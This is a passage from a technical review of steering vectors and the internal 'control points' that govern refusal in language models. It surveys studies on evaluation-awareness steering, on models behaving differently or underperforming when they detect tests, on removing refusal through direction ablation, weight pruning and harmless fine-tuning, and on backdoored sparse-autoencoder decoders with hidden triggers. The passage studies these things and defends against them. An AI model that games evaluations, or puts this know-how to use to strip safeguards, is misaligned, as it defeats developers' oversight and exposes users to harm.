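The explanation may be that test awareness covers several beliefs. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorts Qwen3-32B's written reasoning by the kind of test it describes. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described the user as probing its limits. Suppressing both beliefs could therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on which was more common initially.

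A vector may also detect tests but have little connection to the behaviour that worries the developer. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, a small study of Llama 3.1 8B, found that a direction for test awareness distinguished test-like prompts from realistic ones with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same direction did not detect deliberate underperformance.

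### What a control has to show

If a model misbehaves more after steering suppresses its awareness of being tested, the change may show how it would behave in real use, or the steering may have damaged its alignment directly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also steer with control vectors unrelated to testing and compare the results.

The UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team, which Bloom runs, found that such controls can have large effects of their own. Its post, *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*, describes applying Anthropic's approach to GLM-5 in a simulated scenario where a model can resort to blackmail. The details below come from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the post, so they deserve some caution.

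One control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf. By Smith's account, it changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress test awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but never did when steered towards "top shelf", where it often said that it was in an evaluation. The effects did not always grow steadily with steering strength.

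The shelf result undermines the assumption that an unrelated vector is neutral, but it does not rule out that test awareness changes behaviour. The model blackmailed nobody when its output stated that it was in a test, as one would expect if awareness restrains it. The shelf vector may happen to overlap with the model's representation of being tested. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real gaming of evaluations, but wanted more work before relying on them.

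Raj's three controls, in contrast, each had an average effect close to zero, compared with 12.4 percentage points for the real vectors. The controls were random directions of the same length as the real vectors, vectors built from the same examples after randomly swapping the good and bad answers, and random directions that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did.

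The average effect of control vectors can be close to zero even when individual effects are large, because effects in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose five control vectors change the rate of blackmail by −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30 percentage points. Their average is zero, but a designed vector that changes the rate by 25 points would not be unusual, since two of the five controls had larger effects. Researchers therefore need to compare the designed vector with the whole spread of controls. Raj also did this, and in one of the comparisons the designed vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls at 72.5% of settings. Raj treats this result as descriptive rather than as a formal test because there were only 20 controls per setting.

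Random directions are also a lenient comparison. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it overlaps very little with any direction the model uses. A vector computed from two real sentences is much more likely to overlap with one, as the shelf vector seems to have done. That may be why controls looked harmless in Raj's study but not in the GLM-5 study, though the studies also differ in the model, the task and the number of layers steered.

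A convincing control experiment would therefore use many vectors computed from unrelated pairs of sentences. It would test them at the same layers and strengths as the designed vector, using several strengths and both signs. The designed vector would have to change the behaviour more than nearly all the controls. Even then, researchers would need separate evidence that it did so by changing the model's beliefs about the test, since a vector can have a specific effect by some other means.

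Splitting a steering vector into its parts can help identify which part causes an effect. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B at one layer with the difference between prompts that promised automatic grading and prompts that promised a human evaluator. Steering towards automatic grading made the model less aligned. But this vector combines more of "a machine will grade this" with less of "a human will grade this", and either could be responsible. The researchers therefore built another vector from prompts with a human grader and prompts that mentioned no grader. The paper's discussion reports that steering away from the human grader with this second vector did not cause the same misalignment, so removing the human evaluator alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

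All of these test-awareness experiments used whole-layer vectors, and the team working on GLM-5 steered every layer at once. Steering a smaller site might be a cleaner intervention, but it would need the same controls.

### Whether a model can notice the push

Steering a model to be less aware that it is being tested would be self-defeating if the model could detect the steering. Ordinary users can't inject steering vectors, so a model that detected one could reasonably infer that it was being tested. It might also learn to counteract the steering.

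Mishra and colleagues proved that steered activations almost never match any that a prompt could produce, so the information needed to detect steering is present in principle. But the difference may be too small for later layers to detect, and a model might not use it.

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that developers should not count on steering for long, citing how quickly test awareness became a practical problem. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus remarked that a test seemed unrealistic, and by September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests was complicating outside evaluations. In the essay's experiments, steering worked over a narrower range of strengths in larger models.

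That pattern fits the idea that more capable models resist steering better, but the range could also be narrower for other reasons, such as the text collapsing at a lower dose. The experiments tried to steer models against clear, well-known facts, which the essay concedes may do more harm than steering against a vague impression of being in a test. Herbster and colleagues also successfully steered a 70-billion-parameter model, so size alone does not prevent steering. A better test would measure whether models of different sizes can report an injected vector, and whether those that can are harder to steer.

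## How the same sites become weak points

A site that can make a model refuse more can often make it refuse less too. If the site has a nonzero gain for refusal, a small enough push can raise or lower the refusal score, depending on the push's direction. Ablating the site also lowers the score if the site's contribution was raising it. By this symmetry argument, the more control a site gives developers, the more useful it is to attackers.

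The argument can fail when a push is large, because reversing its sign need not reverse its effect. For example, if a push of strength t changes the score by 0.01 t², pushing in either direction raises the score.

Later layers may also combine several sites in a way that makes refusal easier to switch on than off. Suppose five sites each contribute 2 on a harmful request and 0 on a harmless one. If the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 5, changing one site by 6 can switch refusal on or off, since it raises a harmless request from 0 to 6 or lowers a harmful one from 10 to 4. If the model instead refuses whenever any single site exceeds 1, the sites are independent paths to refusal. Raising one site is then enough to switch refusal on, but an attacker has to block all five to switch it off. Training for redundancy is meant to produce this second arrangement.

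Even where the same control point can be used for both steering and attack, an attacker needs access to it, a way to find it, and a model that is still capable after the change.

### How concentrated refusal is

Current models seem to have little working redundancy in their safeguards. Coalson and Hong gave four models 200 harmful prompts and found that projecting out one direction sharply raised the attack success rate in all of them. Adding the same direction induces refusal, as expected from the symmetry argument. Coalson and Hong call this type of safeguard fail-open because the model complies when one part of it is lost, whereas with a fail-closed safeguard the model would still refuse.

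An attacker can weaken the same direction with a prompt, without access to the model's internals. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of adversarial prompt, and all of them reduced the direction's activation, by up to 83%. Since removing the direction is enough to stop refusal, weakening it is a plausible part of how these prompts work. The drop in activation doesn't prove this, though, because the direction comes from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, so any rewording that makes a request look less harmful should lower the activation.

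Later work reports similar fragility at the level of single neurons and in agents, which use software tools as well as writing text.

In an earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for concentration in the weights of two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They separated the weights that matter for refusing harmful requests from those that matter for ordinary tasks, and found that about 3% of weights were critical for safety alone. Removing these raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%. Removing less than 1% was enough when the models also faced adversarial prompts or altered sampling.

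They found that safety was similarly concentrated in a few ranks. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each writing along a single direction, and the number of pieces is the matrix's rank. In the smaller model, about 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 out of 4,096) were critical for safety.

These regions are sparse only relative to the whole model, since 3% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about 200 million numbers. Their size is a bigger obstacle for a developer trying to understand or guard them than for someone who has the weights and wants to change them, because a program can change 200 million numbers as easily as one.

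### Finding the site

Different sets of harmful requests may identify different regions. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four published approaches for finding such regions, including the one Wei and colleagues used. They ran each approach with ten different datasets and divided the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

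For approaches that select weights or neurons, the scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.72. They fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after the researchers excluded components that also matter for ordinary tasks. An approach that looks for safety in adapter weights scored only 0.01 in one model. The researchers could not reproduce the results of a fourth approach, which looks for whole layers.

However, the score can be low even when the regions overlap heavily. Suppose each of ten regions has 100 weights, of which 70 appear in every region and 30 appear in no other. The ten regions then contain 370 different weights, so the score is 70/370, or 0.19, even though any two regions share 70% of their weights. The low scores rule out a single fixed region, but the regions could still share a stable core.

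This uncertainty is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers. A developer who wants to protect a safety region has to know that it includes everything that matters. An attacker needs only one set of changes that works, and someone with the weights can test as many as they like. If many different sets work, an attacker can find one more easily, and the developer has more trouble defining the region to protect.

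### Whether the model stays capable

Removing the weights most important for safety can destroy a model's general abilities along with its safeguards. Wei and colleagues measured capability as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests. The smaller model's score fell from 0.58 to about 0.35 when they removed its top-ranked safety weights without first separating out those needed for ordinary tasks. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.375 because three of the tests have two options per question and three generally have four.

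With the separation, accuracy stayed above 0.5. Wei and colleagues say this mostly preserves the model's usefulness, but a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase about two fifths of the model's lead over guessing. Removing ranks could do less damage. In one test, accuracy remained at 0.58 while the attack success rate reached 71% in ordinary use and more than 90% under two kinds of attack. Any reply without standard refusal phrases counts as a success in these rates, even if it has no usable content.

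Wei and colleagues also found that removing the weights that mattered least for safety made the model slightly more resistant to attack, while removing weights at random made it less resistant. Researchers can therefore use an analysis that finds weak points to identify possible improvements as well.

The evidence is thinner for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes removing refusal at frontier scale as uncertain and often damaging to performance. It adds that nobody outside the developers knows whether the newest large releases resist such removal. The Llama 2 results show that a model can remain capable after losing its safeguards, but they don't show how much capability a much larger model would lose.

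### When harmless steering weakens refusal

A developer can weaken refusal by accident while steering for something else. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering that a company might apply to its own product. One made three open models more willing to help, and the other made them answer in JSON. Both steering vectors came entirely from harmless examples.

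The compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, though only from 2% to zero in Llama 3 8B. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers by 6 to 13 percentage points. But the steered models became easier to attack. Automated methods that repeatedly rewrite a harmful request succeeded more than 80% of the time, and nearly 99% in some cases. The attackers could only send prompts and had no access to the steering.

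The compliance vector is a refusal vector with its sign reversed, so its result comes close to demonstrating the symmetry argument directly. The JSON result is more surprising, but Xiong and colleagues trace both results to the first few tokens of the reply, where a model usually begins its refusal. A vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes the usual refusal opening less likely, and the model then tends to continue as it began.

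Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited a wider range of vectors in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors targeted traits not explicitly tied to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple adversarial prompts, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points, and by as much as 57.

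How far a prompt's activation sits above the refusal threshold can explain the difference. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction is above 2, and a steering vector lowers that activation by 1.5. A plain harmful request with an activation of 6 falls to 4.5, and the model still refuses. If an adversarial prompt has already lowered the activation to 3, steering lowers it to 1.5, and the model complies. Testing a steered model only on plain requests can therefore miss most of the damage.

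Some vectors had the opposite effect and lowered the attack success rate by up to 50 points, though at least one of these also made the models refuse more harmless requests. The angle between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the vector's effect much better than the trait's meaning did. Under one kind of adversarial prompt, this angle explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

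The overlap is only part of the cause, so the angle is more useful as a warning sign than as a complete explanation. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from each vector before steering, the average change in attack success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Other directions may also affect refusal, or later layers may rebuild the removed part.

### Separating the safety cost

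Two members of the same team later found a more effective correction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) use optimisation to select which direction to remove from a steering vector. They aim to restore the model's refusal of harmful requests without losing the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse more harmless requests.

They tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The table shows attack success rates averaged over all behaviours and attacks, with the worst single case in brackets.

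| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% (43.5%) | 35.0% (63.5%) | 33.6% (61.4%) | 15.7% (29.5%) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% (20.6%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 7.5% (20.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% (4.7%) | 12.5% (51.2%) | 10.8% (51.4%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering and brought Llama close to its original level of safety. The correction also worked on three kinds of attack that were not used in training.

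The corrected vectors kept most or all of their intended effect, averaging 105% of it in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the corrected vectors raised the refusal rate by up to 4 percentage points over the original vectors, but never by more than about 3 points over the unsteered model.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm to safety can be separated from the useful effect, but this depends on both constraints. In one test on Llama, false refusals rose by 13 points without the limit on them and by 50 points without either constraint. The study covers only three models and mainly three behaviours, which the researchers chose because they respond well to steering. The results give developers good reason to correct a vector before using it, but each corrected vector still needs its own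 safety tests.

The Llama results also show that reversing a vector that weakens refusal does not reliably strengthen refusal, which limits the symmetry argument. In the Qwen models, adding the original vectors mostly weakened safety and subtracting them often strengthened it, but in Llama either could weaken it. Under one kind of attack on Llama, adding the vectors at the strongest settings raised the attack success rate by 30 points, and subtracting them raised it by 24 points.

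### Tampered components

The software used for steering can also introduce a weak point. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns an activation into readable features and a decoder that turns those features back into an activation. If a developer steers with the autoencoder, the rebuilt activation can replace the original inside the running model, which lets whoever supplied the decoder influence everything the later layers compute.

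*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) tested this risk by altering only the decoder, not the language model or the encoder. Suppose a feature has a reading of 2 and the decoder multiplies that reading by (1, 0), giving (2, 0). If someone changes (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), the output becomes (2, 0.2). The feature's reading is still 2, but the decoder now adds a small steering vector whenever the feature is active.

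As a harmless test, the researchers tried to make three models add an unrequested line that prints "Hello World" to their code. With the tampered autoencoders, the line appeared in 92% of answers from Gemma 3 4B and 88% from both Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B (medians across layers). It never appeared with the original autoencoders.

Results on standard quality checks often barely changed. At the nine layers Ahlers and colleagues tested, the error in rebuilding activations rose by at most about 4%. A measure of how well the model still predicts text changed by less than one percentage point in Gemma and Llama, but fell by 16 points at one Qwen layer, where a comparison with a trusted original would have raised suspicion.

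Making the behaviour depend on a cue in the prompt was much less reliable. At the best layer in Gemma, the model added the line when the cue was present and left it out otherwise on 98.6% of tasks, so a hidden trigger is possible. But the median across layers was only 9% to 14% in the three models.

An autoencoder that only reads activations cannot change the output in this way, so the risk applies when developers insert its reconstruction into the model. Ahlers and colleagues suggest signing the files, recording where they came from, and testing the model and autoencoder together on varied prompts, but they did not test these defences. Their experiment used a single conspicuous line of code, so it doesn't show that a tampered autoencoder could remove refusal or evade a careful review.

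### Which risks need open weights

Most of these risks also apply to closed models, though the people who pose them have different kinds of access.

| Who | How they can exploit a control point | Possible with closed weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Prompts that weaken refusal, especially if the developer's steering has already reduced the margin | Yes |
| Fine-tuning customers | Training that changes the weights | Yes, if the provider offers it |
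| Component suppliers | A tampered part that the developer runs inside the model | Yes |
| Insiders and intruders | Direct changes to weights or activations | Yes, with access to the developer's systems |
| Members of the public | Direct changes to weights or activations | No |

An attacker with open weights therefore doesn't need to break in or work for the developer, and doesn't face the developer's other defences. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that people who run a model themselves can easily disable any input and output filters, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. A closed model may still have a working filter even if one of its control points has been weakened.

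The developer of a closed model can also correct a mistake after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that prevention alone is not enough once the weights are public.

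Models with their safeguards removed are already common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original releases of such models on one public model hub between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. The figures count repositories rather than distinct models, and an AI classifier sorted them. They include models altered by fine-tuning, so they don't measure how often people exploit a single direction. With so many copies available from other accounts, taking down one release has little effect.

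## What fine-tuning does to control points

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when every training example is harmless. This is puzzling if refusal depends on a small part of the model, because a small change spread over billions of weights should almost never disrupt that part.

### Why a random change should do little harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, make this intuition precise with a null model, a simple baseline in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. They measure damage to a behaviour as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to ideal responses. If the original model is already optimal for the behaviour, a small weight change Δ does damage of about

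½ Δᵀ F Δ

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. The directions with large eigenvalues are the sensitive ones. If the model has n weights and Δ has length η and a random direction, the average damage is

η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

Suppose there are 1,000 directions, of which ten have an eigenvalue of 100 and the rest have zero. A random change of length 1 does 0.5 damage on average, while a change of the same length within the ten sensitive directions does 50. The ratio, 1%, equals the share of directions that are sensitive. Wei and colleagues found that 3% of the weights in Llama 2 were safety-critical. If the same share of directions were sensitive, a random change would do about 3% of the damage of an equally large change confined to those directions.

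The null model therefore predicts that harmless fine-tuning is safe. This prediction depends on the change being random and the sensitive directions staying the same throughout training. Springer and colleagues argue that both assumptions are wrong.

### How curvature can bend the path

Fine-tuning follows the slope of the training loss, and the slope changes as the weights move. If g is the slope at the start and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, then after training for a time t the weights have moved by about

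−t g + ½ t² H g

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions entirely while the second leads into them.

A simple example is a model with two weights, x and y, that both start at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −x + xy, and the damage to refusal is ½y². At the start, the loss slopes only in x, so training moves x first. As x grows, the loss also slopes in y, so y starts to move too. After training time t, x is about t and y is about −½t², which is −0.005 at t = 0.1 and −0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time quadruples the movement in y and multiplies the damage by 16.

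Springer and colleagues generalise this with three conditions. The behaviour must depend almost entirely on a few sensitive directions, the initial slope must have at most a tiny component ε in those directions, and the curvature term H g must have a component of at least γ in them, weighted by their sensitivity. They prove that the weighted movement into the sensitive directions is then at least about

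½ γ t² − ε t

minus terms of order t³. Since damage depends on the square of this movement, they conclude that it grows with at least the fourth power of training time, and they call the degradation "structurally inevitable" under these conditions.

That conclusion is too strong, because the proof leaves an error term of order t³ in the damage, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. Suppose the damage in the toy model is ½ (y + ½ x²)² instead of ½ y². Refusal is still sensitive only to y at the starting point, so the three conditions hold. But the harmless combinations of weights now lie along the curve y = −½ x², which fine-tuning happens to follow closely. The damage then grows with roughly the eighth power of t and stays negligible for much longer. An appendix rules this example out by adding a limit on how fast the sensitive directions can rotate. Curvature can therefore lead harmless training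 into a sensitive region, but whether it does so in a real model depends on the shape of that region.

### How far the data support the theorem

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on small Qwen and Llama models. They did not measure γ, which would take a great deal of computation, or check whether damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

A few large eigenvalues dominate the estimated F, as the theory requires. However, the estimate uses the gradients of only 100 safe responses, each compressed to 4,096 numbers. With one gradient per response, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues can be above zero, so some of this concentration comes from the estimation method.

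They also fine-tuned the models on several datasets, changing all the weights in some runs and training only a small adapter in others. A language model scored the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B, adapter | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, adapter | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
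| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on a hundred mathematics problems made it almost as harmful as fine-tuning it on bad medical advice did, which the null model can't explain. But training a Llama adapter on mathematics or summaries did no measurable harm, so the damage isn't inevitable in practice.

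Springer and colleagues put the actual weight change into the damage formula to predict which datasets are dangerous. When training changed all the weights, this score generally separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones. It missed one set of harmless-looking examples that other researchers had selected because they weaken safety, and it did not clearly track harm when training used adapters. A developer needs the finished weights to compute the score, so it is available before safety testing but not before training. The score measures how much the weight change overlaps with sensitive directions, whatever caused the overlap, so it is not evidence that curvature in particular was the cause.

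### Heads that refusal shares with other behaviours

Harmless training can also change a small control point in a simpler way. Gradient descent changes the parts of a model that affect its output on the training examples, and refusal may use some of the same parts.

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found signs that refusal and hallucination overlap inside the model. When they steered Llama 3 8B away from a direction for false answers, its accuracy on a truthfulness test rose from 14% to 20%, but the attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 28%. Stronger steering raised accuracy to 26% and the attack success rate to 75%.

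To find the heads involved, they switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a wrong answer and a right one fell. If switching off a head lowers the wrong answer's log-probability by 0.5 and the right one's by 0.1, the head scores 0.4 and supports the wrong answer. They did the same for refusals and harmful replies, and found a notable overlap between the heads that support wrong answers and those that support refusal.

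When Mahmoud and colleagues intervened on the 20 most important shared heads, the attack success rate rose substantially. The intervention also strengthened other heads, so the result may not be due to the shared heads alone. They infer that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal by suppressing these heads as it makes the model more accurate. This is plausible, but while the experiments show that the heads matter for refusal, they don't establish that fine-tuning weakens refusal this way.

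Fine-tuning the same model on common-sense questions raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 9.2% when it changed all the weights, and to 2.9% with an adapter. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this damage by using a sparse autoencoder to separate refusal features from hallucination features in the shared heads, then removing the part of every training update along the refusal features. The attack success rate ended at 0.6%, and accuracy on the questions was 83%, compared with 81% for the ordinary adapter. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, the attack success rate was 4% with their method and 55% with the ordinary adapter.

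Springer and colleagues criticise defences of this kind for addressing only the start of training. But removing the sensitive part of every update also removes whatever curvature adds along those directions. Blocking all movement in y prevents any damage in the first version of the toy model, but it causes damage in the version with the curved safe region, because y stays at 0 while the safe region bends away. A fixed set of protected directions therefore works only as long as the directions that matter stay roughly the same during training.

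### When harmless examples teach a model to comply

The training examples most likely to affect a refusal mechanism are those that activate it. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied examples that pair helpful answers with harmless requests the model initially refuses, perhaps because they resemble harmful ones. Training on these examples teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse, which can include ones it should still refuse.

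Two conditions must both hold. The model must initially refuse many of the training requests, and the requests must not share a superficial feature that it can learn to ignore. In one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B initially refused more than 90% of the requests in each of two training sets. The attack success rate was 5% after training on the set with an easy feature to ignore and 69% after training on the set without one. When there was no such feature but the model initially refused only a third of the requests, the rate was 11%. Each setup had only one training run, so small differences between the rates mean little, but the gap between 5% and 69% is large.

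These attack success rates count any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which overstates the harm. On a 1-to-5 scale, training on a dataset that met both conditions raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.0 to 2.8, compared with 4.6 for explicitly harmful answers and 1.1 for ordinary instruction data. An automated content filter flagged nothing in the dataset that met both conditions, so checking the content of training data isn't enough to protect a model offered for fine-tuning. A provider would also need to check how often the original model refuses the submitted requests.

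If one direction carries refusal of both harmful and merely suspicious requests, a model can fit the new examples by weakening that direction, which reduces both kinds of refusal. Concentration makes this damage more likely, because the training signal from every wrongly refused request acts on the same site. Developers who train a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, a common and reasonable aim, may therefore also weaken its refusal of harmful ones.

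Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in the weights, but the evidence there is weaker. They compared the weight changes from this training with those from training on the same harmless answers paired with their original requests. The two sets of changes were fairly similar overall, with a cosine of 0.62. Among the 5% of weights where they differed most, the cosine was −0.06, and the changes from this training were slightly closer to those from harmful training. But choosing the weights with the largest differences would lower the cosine between any two sets of changes.

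### What happens to the refusal directions

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked refusal inside Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning. They described it with a refusal cone, the set of all positive combinations of a few directions (four in the detailed results). They then used ten harmful examples to train small edits to the model's activations, keeping its original weights frozen.

| Measure | Before | After ordinary training | After protected training |
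|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of harmful requests with the original refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Strength along those directions, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the refusal directions | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Asif and Amiri measured drift by extracting the refusal directions again after training and comparing them with the originals. Interference is the length of the part of a training update that lies along the original refusal directions, divided by the update's full length. With four directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random update would score about 0.03. The score was already 0.12 at the start, so the updates overlapped with the refusal directions from the beginning and curvature wasn't needed to create the overlap. This is unsurprising for harmful examples, and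 it doesn't show how training on harmless examples begins.

The changes were largest in the middle layers. Refusal also became less evenly spread across the four directions. They initially had almost equal shares of the activation along them, but after ordinary training one had 46% and the weakest had 14%.

The alignment figures seem far too high to reflect refusal alone. By Asif and Amiri's definition, an alignment of 0.91 means that four directions out of 4,096 hold about 83% of the activation's squared length. These directions may also include something common to all prompts, in which case the fall in alignment could partly reflect a general change in the model.

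The protected training adds a penalty to the usual loss for any edit along the refusal directions:

total loss = task loss + λ × (squared length of the edit along the refusal directions)

A larger λ protects refusal more strongly but leaves the model less freedom to learn the task. In one series of tests, a moderate penalty cut the attack success rate from 41% to 12% and lowered the utility score from 0.781 to 0.772. The strongest penalty brought the attack success rate back to its original 7%, with a utility score of 0.749.

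Asif and Amiri also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless data, though for these runs they report only behaviour, not the internal measures.

| Training data | Attack success rate, ordinary adapter | Attack success rate, protected | Task accuracy, ordinary adapter | Task accuracy, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 36% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
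| General instructions | 37% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The protected model fell further behind the ordinary adapter on mathematics after training on the harmful examples, scoring 67% against 76%. The two methods differ in more than the penalty, since the adapter changes the model's weights and the protected method does not. The version without a penalty is a fairer baseline, and its 41% shows that freezing the original weights does not protect refusal.

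An attack success rate of about 36% after harmless training is far above the 2.9% that Mahmoud and colleagues found with an adapter on a similar model. Wang and colleagues found almost no harm from training on ordinary instructions. The studies used different data, training settings and ways of scoring replies. Harmless fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusal, but a developer can't use any one of these figures to predict how much it will weaken refusal in another model.

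### Traces that an auditor can read

Training a model to refuse seems to build on neurons that already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Base models, which have had no such training, contain these neurons in their late layers. Steering them changes the content of a base model's replies, whereas after alignment training it can change whether the model refuses.

Shone and Dunlap similarly find that other kinds of fine-tuning reuse neuron functions from pretraining. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their test models included some with backdoors that made them misbehave only when a trigger was present, some that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped identify the neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped auditors discover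 hidden behaviours from the weights.

Reuse makes this kind of audit easier. If fine-tuning strengthens a neuron whose function is already known, an auditor can use that function as a clue to what the model has learned. If fine-tuning built a new mechanism instead, the auditor would first have to work out what that mechanism does.

Narrow fine-tuning also leaves clear traces in a model's activations, and comparing these activations with the original model's can reveal what the training was about. The traces seem to be a form of overfitting, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes them. Audits of models trained on one narrow task may therefore make hidden behaviours look easier to find than they would be after broader training. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour could also add such text deliberately.

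### Steering during training

Control points can also protect a model from picking up unwanted traits during fine-tuning. Anthropic researchers introduced one such method, preventative steering, in 2025. It uses persona vectors, which are steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. The method adds the unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

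Training changes the weights only as much as is needed to fit the data. Suppose fitting the data raises a model's activation along a sycophancy direction from 0 to 3. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the 3. If the developer injects 3 along that direction throughout training, the weights don't need to change to produce it, and the activation returns to 0 when the developer removes the injection. With an injection of 2, the weights would change to produce the remaining 1, while with an injection of 5 they would change to produce −2, which could make the finished model too reluctant to agree with anyone.

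In Anthropic's tests, the method limited the unwanted traits with little or no drop in MMLU scores, though MMLU is a narrow measure of side effects. The developer needs a vector for each trait before training begins, so the method does not directly protect against traits nobody anticipated.

Asif and Amiri's penalty discourages changes along a protected direction even when they would help the model fit the training data, while preventative steering removes the training pressure to make those changes. Preventative steering should conflict less with learning the task, but it depends on choosing a steering strength that matches that pressure. Applied to refusal, it would mean deliberately weakening refusal during training so that the weight updates don't weaken it.

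### Whether an old steering vector still works

The measurements from *RefusalGuard* suggest that fine-tuning partly moves and partly bypasses the refusal directions but does not erase them. A drift of 0.31 corresponds to an average overlap of 0.69 between the old and new directions, far more than chance would produce. Harmful requests activated the old directions only about two thirds as strongly as before, so some of the safeguard went unused.

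If 0.69 is typical of a single direction, a push of length 1 along the old refusal vector is a push of 0.69 along the new one, so matching the original effect takes a push about 45% larger. The length-1 push also has a component of length 0.72 in other directions, which may cause side effects. Projecting out the old direction would likewise leave part of the new one in place, which affects attackers as well as developers.

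Injecting the original refusal vector into the fine-tuned model tests whether later layers still respond to it, which extracting the directions again can't show. If the model starts refusing again, fine-tuning mainly stopped harmful requests from activating the direction. If it doesn't, the later layers have changed too. Herbster and colleagues restored honesty with a direction from before fine-tuning, which suggests that later layers can still respond to an old signal.

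A steering vector made before fine-tuning is a good starting point, but a developer should measure its direction, strength and side effects again on the fine-tuned model.

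## Spreading or hiding control points

A developer who can't stop people from reaching a control point can instead spread the behaviour over several sites, so that losing one matters less, or make the site harder to find. Control theorists have studied both approaches for networks whose actuators or nodes may fail or come under attack.

### Surviving the loss of an actuator

Pequito, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem*, look for the fewest actuators that keep a linear network controllable after any *s* of them fail. Actuators may fail from wear or from sabotage, as in the Stuxnet attack on industrial controllers.

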